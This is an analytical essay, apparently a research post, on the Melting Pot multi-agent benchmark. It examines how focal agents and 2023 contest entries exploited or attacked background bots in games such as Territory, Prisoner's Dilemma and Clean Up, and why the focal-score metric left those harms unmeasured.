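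$$\frac{1}{w} > \frac{1.2}{w+5},$$

which holds whenever $w$ is below 25. The version in the suite is called Dense, so the walk is probably much shorter than that. The focal score therefore favours red, although each red mushroom eaten in place of a green one costs the two bots 0.8 in total.

There is also an orange mushroom. Eating it reduces the eater's reward by 0.1 and destroys each red mushroom with a probability of 25%. An agent that gets its reward from red mushrooms has no reason to eat an orange one.

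In Gift Refinements, players pick up tokens that are worth 1 each when consumed. If a player instead gives a token away, the recipient gets three tokens of a more refined type. Giving away one of those triples it again, but the resulting tokens can't multiply further. The bots in scenario 0 keep giving whether or not the focal agent gives anything back. Agapiou and colleagues advise the agent to find a bot with tokens and accept its gifts.

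When the bot gives away a raw token, it loses the 1 it could have consumed, and the agent gains 3. If the agent sent one of the three back, it would keep 2 and the bot would get 3. By keeping all three, the agent gets 1 more and the bot gets 3 less. The agent's presence also draws gifts away from the other bots, which would have received three tokens from each gift. In scenario 5, by contrast, the bots pass on refined tokens as well as raw ones, so a gift to them can come back multiplied and giving can benefit the agent.

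Clean Up shows most clearly that living off others is not always harmful. In scenario 0, three focal players join four bots that clean the river and rarely eat, leaving most of the apples for others. Agapiou and colleagues write that the only way to maximise social welfare there is for the focal players to eat. Apples grow fastest when two players clean at once, and the four bots already spend much of their time in the river, so extra cleaners would add little. By design, focal players who waste time on cleaning score lower. In the 2021 version, exploiters earned 722.6 and the best of the other agents earned 380.3. Most of that gap probably reflects apples that nobody else would have eaten.

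Scenario 7 is harder to judge. Two focal players join five bots, each of which cleans only if at least three other players are cleaning. Once all five bots have started, each sees four others cleaning, so they continue without the focal players' help. The designers say that the focal players can then "safely free-ride". They also say that it takes at least three focal individuals to get the bots to start cleaning, which cannot be right because the scenario has only two.

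The bots do badly here mostly because of their own rule, which keeps all five in the river although two cleaners would be enough. Focal players who kept cleaning would not relieve them, because the bots respond to the number of cleaners, and extra cleaners give them more reason to stay. If nobody had started cleaning, the river would have become too dirty for apples to grow, and the bots would have earned nothing.

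Focal agents do more damage when they eat the food that the bots produce for themselves. In Chemistry: Two Metabolic Cycles, players carry molecules to keep two food-producing reactions going. In scenario 3, two focal agents join six bots that already run both reactions. According to Agapiou and colleagues, the agents can help speed things up or "mostly be parasitically consuming food generated by the bots". Every portion they eat is one that a bot could have eaten, so the bots are worse off than if the agents had stood still.

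### Harm that belongs to the role

In some games, a player's role is to harm others. In Predator-Prey, predators earn reward by eating prey, and prey earn 1 for eating an apple or 18 for eating an acorn. Eaten prey return after 200 steps. Prey can protect each other, because a predator can't eat one if the prey nearby outnumber the predators. An acorn takes a long time to eat, and prey can't move while eating it, so prey caught then may lose the reward of 18 as well as 200 steps of foraging.

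In scenario 1 of the Alley Hunt version, five focal predators hunt eight bots, and the designers recommend blocking the passage out of the safe grass where the prey start. A policy that spared the prey would score badly, but only because the predators' task is to hunt. A predator's score is weak evidence of how the same agent would treat strangers in a game that gave it a choice.

A predator can also choose to eat other predators, which earns no reward but removes a competitor. Agapiou and colleagues warn against this when there are five focal predators, because more prey escape when fewer predators guard the passage. In scenario 2, the other four predators are bots. The focal predator could remove one of them for 200 steps, but that might weaken the blockade it also depends on. The designers recommend working together, but they don't say which policy would earn more.

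Paintball and Hidden Agenda are team contests. In Paintball, teams zap each other while fighting over flags or a hill. Hidden Agenda has four crewmates, who try to deposit 32 gems, and one impostor, whose beam freezes a crewmate for the rest of the episode. The impostor wins when only one crewmate is still active. In Scenario 1, the impostor is focal and the crewmates are bots that are not very good at detecting it. One side's reward is the negative of the other's, so every focal win is a loss for the bots. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues excluded purely competitive games when they measured bots' returns.

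The losses are less clear-cut when bots play on both sides. In scenario 2 of Hidden Agenda, two focal crewmates and two bot crewmates face a bot impostor. If the group votes the impostor out, two bots win and one loses, so the average return of the three bots is positive. That average would not show the harm to the impostor, even though causing it is the crewmates' goal.

### Bots and rules that make harm costly

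In another group of scenarios, an agent that mistreats a bot soon loses reward itself. The bots in four of the Coins scenarios respond when their partner takes coins of their colour.

| Coins scenario | What sets the bot off | What the bot does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three of its coins within 150 steps | Takes coins of both colours for 150 steps |
| 2 | One of its coins | Takes coins of both colours for 100 steps |
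| 3 | Three of its coins within 150 steps | Goes after the agent's coins for 75 steps, then takes both colours for 75 |
| 4 | One of its coins within 100 steps | Goes after the agent's coins for 50 steps, then takes both colours for 50 if the agent has stopped |

Agapiou and colleagues advise collecting only coins of one's own colour in all four scenarios. In scenarios 3 and 4, the bot starts by prioritising coins that hurt its partner, even when that leaves it worse off. The bots in scenarios 2 and 4 also react to the first coin of the other colour that an agent takes, so the agent can't take a few without consequences.

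The bots in Clean Up scenarios 4 to 6 stop cleaning when too few others clean, but they don't attack anyone. In scenario 4, six focal players meet one bot that cleans only while at least two others are cleaning. The bot in scenario 6 needs three. Scenario 5 has two bots that also need three, but each counts the other toward the three, so they are a little easier to start. If the focal players all stay in the orchard, the bots do too, and the river fills with pollution. The focal players can get a good score only by doing part of the cleaning.

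Daycare's rules have a similar effect. One player is a parent who can pick fruit from trees, and the other is a child who can reach only shrubs. If the child goes 200 steps without eating, it has a tantrum and leaves the game for 100 steps, during which the parent cannot earn any reward. A focal parent that neglects a bot child therefore loses reward, even though the bot does nothing to punish the parent. The designers still describe a trade-off between helping the child and eating, so the best-scoring parent may help only enough to prevent tantrums.

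An agent can also lower its own score by clumsily harming bots. In one group of scenarios in Collaborative Cooking, a game about preparing soup, the bots are competent cooks. Agapiou and colleagues found that an agent acting at random scored higher there than any trained agent. It stayed out of the bots' way, while the trained agents interfered with them.

Some bots cooperate only after being punished. In scenario 8 of the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, the bot defects until its partner defects in return, then switches to copying its partner's last move. The designers say the best strategy is to defect until the bot changes, then cooperate. The punishment takes away the high reward the bot was getting from a cooperative partner, but it also leads to steady cooperation, which gives the bot more reward than endless mutual defection would. The focal agent benefits from the harm. Whether the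 bot loses overall depends on whether its outcome is compared with exploiting a cooperative partner or with endless mutual defection.

### Harm up to a limit

Bots that forgive a fixed number of offences give an agent a reason to commit exactly that many. For example, the seven bots in scenario 4 of Chicken: Arena each forgive an agent for playing hawk once, so an agent that never played hawk would score lower than one that played it once against each bot.

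In scenario 5, each bot switches to hawk permanently after meeting one, two or three hawks, and the agent isn't told which. Agapiou and colleagues write that the agent can play hawk against each bot $k$ times, where $k$ is the number that makes the bot switch. But by their own description of the rule, the $k$-th hawk triggers the switch, so the agent can play hawk at most $k-1$ times (zero, one or two) without triggering it.

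The agent can't find the limit safely, because the only sure test is to exceed it. Doing so makes a bot switch, and that bot can then make the others switch too, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Clean Up scenario 8 contains a milder case. Its bot cleans for at least 200 steps whatever the focal players do, and afterwards only if others clean. Focal players can spend those 200 steps eating while the bot cleans. The designers add that focal players can score higher if some of them briefly clean, which keeps the bot cleaning for longer.

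The designers give inconsistent advice on bots when the agent doesn't know how much defection they will tolerate. In the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, they note that defecting once against a bot that forgives the first offence would in principle raise the agent's reward. They recommend cooperating anyway, because the agent can't tell this bot from one that never forgives, and a test could ruin the rest of the episode. The agent faces the same problem in Chicken: Arena, where the bots in scenario 3 retaliate after one hawk move but until then behave just like the more forgiving bots in scenario 4. Yet for scenario 4, the designers recommend playing hawk once against each bot.

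## What happened to background players when their returns were measured in 2021?

In the 2021 paper that introduced Melting Pot, background players earned more on average alongside prosocial agents, trained on the average reward of all players, than alongside self-interested agents, trained on their own reward. Yet the self-interested agents scored higher in most of the same scenarios. Leibo and colleagues also proposed the background players' returns as a secondary metric in that paper.

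### What the designers proposed

Leibo and colleagues intended the focal score for comparing learning algorithms. They wrote that anyone deciding whether trained agents suit a practical application will have other things to consider, and can measure some of them in the same scenarios. The background players then stand in for people. If trained agents lower the background players' returns, they might also harm humans.

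The main secondary metric is the background per-capita return, the mean return of the bots. In the notation used earlier for the focal score, with $n = N - m$ bots, it is

$$\bar{R}_{\text{background}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-c_i)\,\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

A fall in background players' returns when focal agents join the game would point to "negative externalities", which Leibo and colleagues describe as side effects on the wider population but not on the focal one. They also suggested measuring inequality among the background players to see whether any harm or benefit is spread evenly.

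### How they tested it

In an appendix, Leibo and colleagues tested both metrics with three algorithms. A3C and V-MPO are general-purpose, while OPRE is designed for games with several agents. The researchers trained a self-interested and a prosocial version of each algorithm on each game. Each version trained as a group for a billion steps, with one agent per seat. They trained each group only once, so luck could account for some of the differences within a single game.

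The prosocial agents shared reward only with the agents they trained with, so any benefit to the background players came from behaviour learned with other partners.

Leibo and colleagues normalised the background returns in the same way as the focal returns. The normalised values show which focal agents the background players did best with, but not how much their rewards differed. A lowest average of 40 and a highest of 44 would become 0 and 1, and so would a lowest of 4 and a highest of 44. The paper's table of raw scores covers only focal returns, so readers can't convert the background values back.

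The experiment also compares focal populations only with each other, so it can show that bots did better with one kind of agent than with another, but not how they would have done without focal agents.

The inequality metric, background positive-income equality, is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. It treats negative returns as zero. If $r_i^+$ is bot $i$'s return after that adjustment, equality is

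$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left|r_i^+ - r_j^+\right|}{2n\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i^+}.$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the gaps in earnings between all pairs of bots, with each pair counted twice. In episode A of the earlier Clean Up example, the four bots earned 12, 8, 6 and 4. The six gaps add up to 26, so the top is 52. The bottom is 2 × 4 × 30 = 240, so equality is 1 − 52/240, or about 0.78. The next table compares this with three other invented outcomes.

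| Returns of the 4 bots | Mean | Equality |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 8, 6, 4 | 7.5 | 0.78 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| 30, 0, 0, 0 | 7.5 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | undefined |

Halving every bot's return leaves equality unchanged, so the metric is only informative alongside the mean return. Leibo and colleagues write that equality is 0 when only one bot has a positive return, but their formula gives $1/n$ for $n$ bots, which is 0.25 for four and about 0.14 for seven. If no bot earns anything, the formula divides zero by zero.

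### Which scenarios they left out

Leibo and colleagues excluded the zero-sum games. They also excluded every scenario in which focal players were the majority, because they wanted a large enough sample of bots in each scenario. Judging by their scenario descriptions, this second exclusion removed 23 of the 62 scenarios in the remaining games, including both scenarios of Commons Harvest: Open.

Sample size is a good reason to leave these scenarios out of the equality results, because 11 of the 23 have only one bot, and a single bot can't have an unequal share. Sample size is a weaker reason to leave out the background return, since the researchers could have averaged it over more episodes.

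The exclusion matters because bots meet focal players most often when focal players are the majority. Suppose players in the eight-player Prisoner's Dilemma meet at random. A bot's next partner is focal one time in seven when one focal agent joins seven cooperative bots, and six times in seven when six focal players join two bots. In the 2021 version, a cooperator gets 3 from another cooperator and 0 from a defector. Focal players who defect on bots therefore lower each bot's average payoff per encounter by about 0.43 when there is one focal player and 2.57 when there are six.

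The experiment included the scenario with one visitor but not the one with six focal players. It also left out the Territory: Open scenario in which the designers thought eight focal players would often be right to zap a lone bot early. It therefore did not measure the harm a focal majority does to a few background players.

### How the bots fared

The bots' average return was higher with the prosocial variant of each of the three algorithms. Leibo and colleagues found this unsurprising because the prosocial agents had trained to increase other players' rewards.

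The notable exceptions were the Chemistry and Collaborative Cooking games. Leibo and colleagues attribute these to the prosocial agents' failure to learn the games. When agents share reward, one of them can receive reward for the others' work and learn to do very little, which researchers call the "lazy agent" problem. The raw scores fit this explanation in Chemistry: Metabolic Cycles, where self-interested OPRE agents scored 237.9 each when playing with their training partners and prosocial ones scored 5.1. Agents that can't keep the reactions going probably don't help the bots much either.

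The explanation works less well for Collaborative Cooking, because the self-interested agents didn't learn that game either. All six versions scored 0.0 with their training partners. The raw scores also suggest that the prosocial variants weren't always the worse partners. In the version where players can move around the whole kitchen, a random visitor earned 247.8 alongside three bots. The visitor is unlikely to have made that much soup by itself, so the players probably all get the reward when any of them delivers a soup.

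If they do, a visitor's score also shows how well the bots did. V-MPO visitors earned 161.5 and prosocial V-MPO visitors earned 251.7, so the bots would have done much better with the prosocial variant. The order was reversed for OPRE, where self-interested visitors earned 230.6 and prosocial visitors earned 206.2.

In Chicken, the prosocial variants greatly increased the bots' average return but slightly reduced equality among them. Leibo and colleagues think this happened because the prosocial agents added cooperators to the game, but not every bot could find one to partner with or exploit. That would create a gap because when a focal player switches from hawk to dove, a bot playing hawk gets 5 instead of 0, while a bot playing dove gets only 3 instead of 2.

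Equality can fall without any bot losing reward. Suppose four bots get 2 each, and then two of them find a dove to exploit and get 5 while the others still get 2. Equality falls from 1 to 0.79. In most other games, the prosocial variants did not reduce equality.

### How far the rankings reverse

Leibo and colleagues report that prosocial agents had lower focal scores overall than self-interested ones. The bots' returns were measured in 39 scenarios, each of which allows three comparisons, one per algorithm. In the raw scores, the self-interested version had the higher focal score in 104 of these 117 comparisons and the prosocial version in 12, with one tie. Nine of the prosocial wins were in Clean Up and Collaborative Cooking.

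On average, the ranking by the bots' returns was the reverse of the ranking by focal score, but the pattern varied between games. The table shows focal scores for five of the scenarios, with "PS" marking the prosocial variants.

| Scenario | A3C | A3C PS | OPRE | OPRE PS | V-MPO | V-MPO PS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken: 1 visitor, 7 doves | 70.2 | 26.4 | 72.4 | 21.2 | 76.7 | 33.7 |
| Stag Hunt: 1 visitor, 7 hare players | 28.6 | 6.6 | 26.4 | 2.4 | 20.8 | 3.7 |
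| Territory: Open: 1 visitor, 8 active bots | 60.4 | 7.1 | 58.2 | 19.3 | 94.2 | 39.0 |
| Metabolic Cycles: visiting specialist bots | 69.8 | 16.6 | 138.6 | 9.4 | 148.2 | 26.3 |
| Clean Up: 3 focal players, 4 altruistic bots | 91.5 | 380.3 | 330.6 | 290.7 | 280.5 | 354.5 |

The reversal is clearest in Chicken, where self-interested visitors earned more than twice as much as prosocial ones, but the bots did far better with prosocial agents across the Chicken scenarios. The two rankings mostly agree in Metabolic Cycles, because the prosocial agents earned little and were also poor partners. They may also agree in Clean Up, at least for A3C and V-MPO, because the prosocial variants scored higher and Leibo and colleagues don't list the game among those where bots did worse with prosocial agents.

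The focal scores are much closer in the scenarios that the experiment left out. Across 22 of those 23 scenarios (omitting one from Clean Up), the self-interested version scored higher in 35 comparisons and the prosocial version in 29, with two ties. Prosocial agents do better when most of the other players are prosocial too. The experiment therefore covered the scenarios where prosocial training lowers focal scores the most, and the reversal would probably be weaker across the whole suite.

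### Why the bots earned more

Leibo and colleagues attribute some of the prosocial agents' low scores to the partners they trained with. The agents had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them in the tests. Where that happened, some of the background players' extra reward came at the prosocial agents' expense.

One Prisoner's Dilemma scenario puts four focal players with four bots that look for cooperative partners, presumably to defect on them. Self-interested focal agents earned between 7.4 and 8.2 there, and prosocial ones earned between 3.2 and 3.4. A bot that defects gets 4 from a cooperator but only 1 from another defector. In the background return, that difference of 3 would appear as a benefit of prosocial agents, even though the bot is harming them.

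In Stag Hunt, by contrast, two players who both hunt stag get 4 each, but one who hunts stag alone gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 2 whatever the partner does. A prosocial visitor that hunts stag among bots that hunt hare therefore scores badly, but each bot still gets 2 from the encounter, as it would from any other visitor.

Bots can also gain when a focal agent is incompetent. In the Territory: Open scenario, the prosocial A3C visitor earned 7.1, slightly less than the 7.5 of an agent that picked its actions at random. An agent that claims few walls leaves more for the bots, whatever reward it trained on. Some of the bots' higher return may therefore come from prosocial agents that had learned too little to compete, and Leibo and colleagues don't separate this from deliberate cooperation. Incompetence probably doesn't explain the whole increase, though, since the prosocial V-MPO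 visitor earned 39.0 in the same scenario.

### Reporting since 2021

In the report on version 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues repeat the proposal for secondary metrics almost word for word but give no results for background players. Their results summary and learning curves cover only focal returns. A second experiment would have produced better evidence than the first, because they trained each algorithm three times per game and had far more scenarios to choose from.

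It would also have suited the stated purpose of Melting Pot, which Agapiou and colleagues present as a way for AI capabilities researchers to consider social consequences before anyone deploys a system. They want to use it to find out, among other things, whether agents will learn policies that distribute returns fairly.

Background returns could also have helped the researchers interpret their results in Coins. The normalised scores there were misleadingly good, and the researchers relied on watching the agents play to see that none cooperated. The bots' returns would have given them a numerical check, because a bot loses 2 whenever an agent takes a coin of the bot's colour.

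The way the software presents a scenario may have discouraged such checks. In *Melting Pot Testing*, LukasSchaefer (2021), a user of the first release, asked the developers for scripts to run the paper's evaluation. Joel Leibo replied that a scenario with three focal agents and five bots has eight players, but that the software gives its number of players as three. This matches the paper's definition of a scenario as a game for the focal players alone. A researcher who treats the scenario like any other game will probably record three returns and have to get the five bots' returns another way.

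Version 2.0 came with standard evaluation scripts, which Agapiou and colleagues hoped would make it easier to re-analyse published results. On the project's repository page, Leibo and colleagues direct users to an evaluation library and a notebook of the version 2.0 results, but they don't mention background players' returns. Researchers can obtain these returns, as the organisers of the 2023 contest later did when they charted them for the top 12 teams.

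Recent work doesn't suggest that reporting these returns has become standard, although a few examples can't show how common it is. The 2025 re-analysis of the contest used the focal score. In *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained a single agent to work with unfamiliar teammates and against unfamiliar opponents, and tested it on Melting Pot and two other suites. They define the agent's goal as maximising team reward and assume that teammates share that reward. Under that assumption, anything that lowers a teammate's reward also lowers the agent's. But in Melting Pot games such as Chicken, each player has its own reward, so an agent can gain from a co-player's loss.

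The clearest recent call to report background returns comes from outside Google DeepMind, in the 2026 *Algorithm Notes* for meltingpot-pz, an independent port of the suite. *Algorithm Notes* warns that a policy can raise the focal score while making the bots worse off. It advises researchers to report background return and total welfare alongside the focal score whenever possible, and also to report either inequality or the return of the worst-off agent. When the developers wrote this, they had not yet built the tools to run such tests in their port.

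## What did entrants to the 2023 contest do to background players?

Several leading teams in the 2023 Melting Pot Contest wrote or trained agents that attacked bots, and the organisers later found that bots often did badly alongside the highest-scoring entries. Some of the same teams built agents that cooperated with bots in other games.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran the contest for NeurIPS 2023, a machine learning conference. More than 600 people took part, in over 100 teams. Prizes for the top three teams totaled $10,000.

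### How the contest worked

Each team submitted a focal population for each of four games: Allelopathic Harvest (16 players), Clean Up (7), Prisoner's Dilemma (8) and Territory: Rooms (9). Trivedi and colleagues report three phases.

| Phase | Scenarios | Episodes per scenario | Teams | Teams above the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 of the held-out ones | 20 | 23 | 8 |
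| Final | 51 held-out | 80 | 23 | 8 |

For the final, each team chose up to three of its earlier submissions, and the best one counted. Eight of the weaker submissions played only 20 episodes per scenario, according to *Beyond the high score*.

According to AIcrowd, which hosted the contest, the organisers averaged an entry's normalised scores within each game, then across the four games. An entry could score above 1, the best baseline's score, so a very good result in one game could make up for poor ones in others. For example, an entry scoring 2.6, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 would average 1.2 and beat the baseline overall, despite falling short of it in three games.

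Before the final, teams could submit twice a day and see the average focal return on the leaderboard. They could therefore test whether a change raised the score, but the leaderboard didn't include its effect on the bots.

### A definition that includes the bots and a score that leaves them out

Trivedi and colleagues define cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals "in ways that also promote social welfare", across many environments and with many kinds of partner. Social welfare includes the background players' returns, but the researchers calculate an entry's cooperative intelligence from the focal players' returns alone.

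The contest's organizers say they used only scenarios in which an agent can achieve its goals while promoting social welfare. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Melting Pot Contest 2023* announcement makes the stronger claim that agents must cooperate to get a high per-capita return.

In the first public Prisoner's Dilemma scenario, focal players visit bots that always cooperate. Cooperation is possible there and benefits both sides, so the scenario meets the organisers' condition, but a focal player scores higher by defecting.

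The contest also had no rule against harming bots. AIcrowd's *MeltingPot Challenge 2023 Official Rules* allowed participants to design and train agents however they liked, as long as the agents didn't connect to outside resources during evaluation. Teams could therefore write fixed rules instead of training agents, or program their agents to attack bots.

### Which bots could respond to harm

The table sorts the 22 public scenarios by how the designers intended the bots to behave. Each number identifies a scenario within its game.

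| What the bots do | Scenarios | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the same behaviour whatever the focal players do | Prisoner's Dilemma 0–2, Clean Up 0–3, Territory 2–3 | 9 |
| Retaliate or stop helping | Prisoner's Dilemma 3–5, Clean Up 4–8 | 8 |
| Attack without provocation | Territory 0–1 | 2 |
| Plant berries of a particular colour, with no stated response to harm | Allelopathic Harvest 0–2 | 3 |

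Only some of the bots with fixed behaviour are easy to exploit. The most profitable targets are the unconditional cooperators in Prisoner's Dilemma 0 and 1. Those in Prisoner's Dilemma 2 always defect, and those in Clean Up 1 never clean. The inert bots in Territory 2 and 3 have no reward to lose.

The Clean Up bots in the second row respond to a lack of cleaning, but they may not respond to other kinds of harm.

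The held-out scenarios varied the mix of players and bots but came from the same distribution as the public ones. Trivedi and colleagues later thought the two sets might have been more alike than they had expected. If so, teams that tuned their agents against the public bots were well prepared for the final.

### Attacks on bots in Territory

The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes five of the leading entries. The teams Marlshmallows and monkey_king wrote rules for each game. Tess-v1 and MeltingTeam trained their agents with reinforcement learning, and rookie combined a trained network with handwritten rules.

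Marlshmallows almost certainly won the contest. Trivedi and colleagues report that a hard-coded entry came first, and although they don't name the team there, the details match Marlshmallows' entry. The winning entry had a separate policy for each game, could tell bots from teammates, avoided enemy fire and navigated with breadth-first search, a standard method for finding shortest paths.

In Territory: Rooms, Marlshmallows' agents begin with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls. If a neighbour doesn't do the same, they treat it as a bot. An agent can usually see only four of the other eight players at the start, so it also fires the claiming beam when it meets a new player. Any player that fires this beam more than eight times must be a bot, because a teammate would have at most eight players to signal to.

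The agents then go to the nearest wall that is unclaimed or belongs to a bot. From step 70, they destroy walls to get to more territory. When they can reach a bot, they try to bring it within range of the zapping beam. They keep out of the bots' firing range, take advantage of the delay before a bot can fire again, and retreat when injured or unable to fire.

Some of this is self-defence, because the bots in two of the public scenarios are aggressors. But the rules as described make no exception for bots that do nothing. They also give the agents a reason to attack bots that own walls, because removing a bot frees its walls for the focal players to claim.

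Team rookie used a similar approach. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, report that their team came second. They thought players in Territory "should be extremely aggressive". Their agents start by painting only the middle wall in each of the four directions, which lets them recognise teammates doing the same. The agents then try to take over other players' territory. Qin and colleagues say this signal prevented fights between teammates and improved the team's results.

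The other entries also used force, but differed in when they used it:

- **Tess-v1** gave its agents an extra reward of 1 for removing a player and 0.75 for capturing a wall. In three of the four copies of the game used for training, a single agent played while the others did nothing. It could therefore earn the larger reward by removing players that posed no threat.
- **MeltingTeam** rewarded zapping other players but penalised firing the beam, which reduced the number of walls its agents destroyed. At this stage two agents trained together among seven idle players.
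- **monkey_king** programmed its agents to paint their own rooms and then stand guard, zapping players that broke in. From step 200, an agent also invades the room above if most of its walls are unclaimed, and attacks anyone inside.

The monkey_king rule is the most restrained of these at the start, but its later attacks are likely to hit inert bots. A player that has claimed few walls after 200 steps is probably doing nothing, so the agents invade the rooms where they're least likely to meet resistance.

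### Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Two teams said they wanted their agents to cooperate with teammates and defect on bots, but neither found a reliable way to do it. MeltingTeam called that strategy ideal, and rookie planned to "weakly cooperate or even strongly defect" with bots.

Team rookie instead made each agent either a cooperator or a defector at the start of its life. An agent collected only tokens that matched its role, and defectors could not start encounters, which was meant to stop them from exploiting teammates. But these rules didn't distinguish bots from teammates, so a bot could do well by approaching a cooperator and a teammate could lose by approaching a defector.

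MeltingTeam decided that using images to tell teammates from bots was too difficult. It trained its agents to cooperate with everyone, giving them a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and nothing for any other outcome, because it expected this to score better than defecting on everyone, including teammates. The bots benefited because the team didn't find a way to target them.

Two other entries also cooperated with bots. Tess-v1 gave its agents an extra reward of 30 for cooperating in an encounter and penalised them for collecting defect tokens. The monkey_king agents tried to cooperate but switched to defection after other players had repeatedly defected on them (five times in the final version). These agents followed hard-coded rules, so hard-coding did not always lead a team to exploit bots.

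Marlshmallows' agents, by contrast, usually defected against everyone. They preferred red (defect) tokens and looked for an encounter once they had collected two tokens of either colour. The description of this policy doesn't mention any way of recognising teammates.

This lowers the payoffs of both groups. The table gives the expected payoff to each side when an agent starts with one token of each kind and collects two more before it meets another player. It uses the standard values of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

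| Encounter | If the agent collects two cooperate tokens | If it collects two defect tokens |
|---|---|---|
| With a bot holding only cooperate tokens | Agent 3.5, bot 2.25 | Agent 4.5, bot 0.75 |
| With a teammate following the same policy | 2.69 each | 1.69 each |

Preferring defect tokens earns the agent 1 more against the bot and lowers the bot's reward by 1.5. When teammates meet, it also lowers each agent's reward by 1, so the policy should do poorly in scenarios with many focal players. Consistent with this, Trivedi and colleagues find that the top-scoring entry overall had one of the lowest estimated abilities in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

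### Zapping players of another colour

In Allelopathic Harvest, where a second zap costs the victim 10 reward, a player's own colour shows which berries it has been planting.

Marlshmallows chose red for its agents. When no ripe berries are available, the agents turn nearby berries red. As they move around, they also zap green players that come within range. The monkey_king agents zap green or blue players if no red or grey players are in the beam's path. They plant red berries even when they get more reward from eating green ones.

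Tess-v1 used rewards to produce similar behaviour. At first, its agents received the same reward for removing a player that planted another colour as for eating a berry. When they focused too much on zapping, the team halved the reward for removals and raised the one for eating. It also added players that acted at random, because agents that trained only with each other eventually all planted red and lost what they had learned about the value of zapping. By the second stage, 12 of the 16 players acted at random.

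These policies can help bots when red is already the common colour. In public scenario 1, the bots plant red, so deterring green planters protects a convention that benefits everyone. But in scenario 0, twelve bots plant green and are unlikely to change. If the four focal players keep a quarter of the 348 plants red, the number of berries that ripen per step falls from about 0.61 to 0.38, assuming all the plants start unripe. The focal players also have fewer berries to eat, but the score does not count the bots' losses from slower ripening or from being zapped.

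Two entries relied less on attacking others, one of them by accident. MeltingTeam tried rewards for zapping but got its best results with only a penalty of 2 for being zapped. Team rookie planned to have its agents turn blue once the berries were all one colour, so that they could recognise each other and attack other players without hitting teammates. But the team mixed up the codes for red and blue, discovered the error on the last day, and did badly in this game.

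### Shared work in Clean Up

The clearest counter-examples come from Clean Up, where focal players earn more when somebody keeps the river clean, so agents that clean for their own benefit also produce apples for the bots.

Marlshmallows' agents line up along a wall at the start. At step 35, the two nearest the water become cleaners and the others only harvest apples. The cleaners start harvesting if they see no dirt for 20 steps or if enough other players are in the water. They go back to cleaning when apples run out. This arrangement can support free-riding bots as well as the focal players.

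The monkey_king agents also form a line and divide the work according to how many teammates they find. In a group of four or more, one always cleans, another cleans when necessary and the rest eat. MeltingTeam rewarded cleaning directly and trained its agents on the average reward of all players. Whenever any player ate an apple, Tess-v1 rewarded agents that had recently cleaned, so its agents had a reason to clean even if others got the food.

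Recognising teammates can still shift work onto bots. The contest appendix describes a scenario in which the bots clean the river if a focal player starts cleaning. The focal players line up to identify each other, get the bots to clean and then spend all their time eating. Trivedi and colleagues say this isn't necessarily antisocial. The bots have less time to eat than they would if the focal players shared the work, but they may still do better than if nobody had started cleaning.

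### What the organisers found

Trivedi and colleagues examined the bots' returns and videos of play for the top 12 teams. They found that bots often earned little alongside teams with high focal returns, a problem that was particularly severe with hard-coded entries. They concluded that many agents worked well within their own group but failed to cooperate with bots. The appendix also compares focal and background returns for each game.

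As in the 2021 experiment, low background returns alone don't prove harm, because a more capable agent will often take a larger share of a limited resource. But the videos and the teams' descriptions make deliberate harm a more likely explanation in at least some cases.

In one video from Territory: Rooms, two focal players work together to remove the only bot, then share the territory. Trivedi and colleagues call this antisocial. They don't say whether the bot was aggressive or inert, which affects how much of the attack could count as self-defence. The public scenarios include single visiting bots of both kinds.

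The organisers had assumed that agents trained by reinforcement learning would not exploit the difference between focal players and bots, but they hadn't allowed for handwritten rules. This fits the entries, because a programmer can easily write a signal for teammates to exchange, whereas MeltingTeam found it too difficult for agents to learn to tell teammates from bots using images. Agents trained by reinforcement learning could still harm bots, however. Tess-v1 trained its agents to remove other players without giving them any way to tell who was a bot.

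Trivedi and colleagues also found that the top two teams did very well in a few games and badly in others. They thought that ranking entries by their scores in each game would have prevented teams from winning this way. This would have made it harder to win with one exceptional result, but the score for each game would still have left out the bots.

The organisers also recalculated the results after discarding the highest and lowest quarters of the episodes, and the team rankings held. This suggests that a few unusual episodes did not determine the rankings. It doesn't show that the highest-ranked entries were cooperative, because the recalculation still used focal returns.

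Trivedi and colleagues concluded that using several measures of social welfare would have done more to prevent antisocial behaviour towards bots. They also repeated the 2021 proposal to study background return. In their description of the NeurIPS session, they had said they wanted to see what kinds of agents current definitions of cooperative intelligence would produce. The contest clearly showed this for the focal score, and they published the problem along with the results.

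### The 2025 re-analysis

*Beyond the high score*, published in September 2025, examines whether the best entries won because they were good at cooperating. It uses a statistical model called a measurement layout, which estimates an entry's abilities from its scores in scenarios with different demands.

The organisers had labelled each of the 51 held-out scenarios with the kinds of cooperative behaviour it demanded, from a list of 16. The re-analysis removed duplicates and kept only the demands associated with lower scores, on the assumption that a demand should make a scenario harder. This left seven: prosocial newcomers, visiting, time pressure, convention following, teaching, forgiveness and reciprocity.

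Some of these names cover more than one behaviour. Teaching and sanctioning appeared in exactly the same scenarios, as did time pressure, partner choice and ostracism. The model therefore can't separate an entry's skill at teaching other players from its skill at punishing them.

Let $\delta_{ij}$ be 1 if scenario $i$ has demand $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. For each entry, the model estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for every demand and a "base chance" $\rho$, which applies when a demand is absent. The predicted score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

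$$\Lambda_i = \prod_{j=1}^{7}\left[(1-\delta_{ij})\rho + \delta_{ij}\theta_j\right].$$

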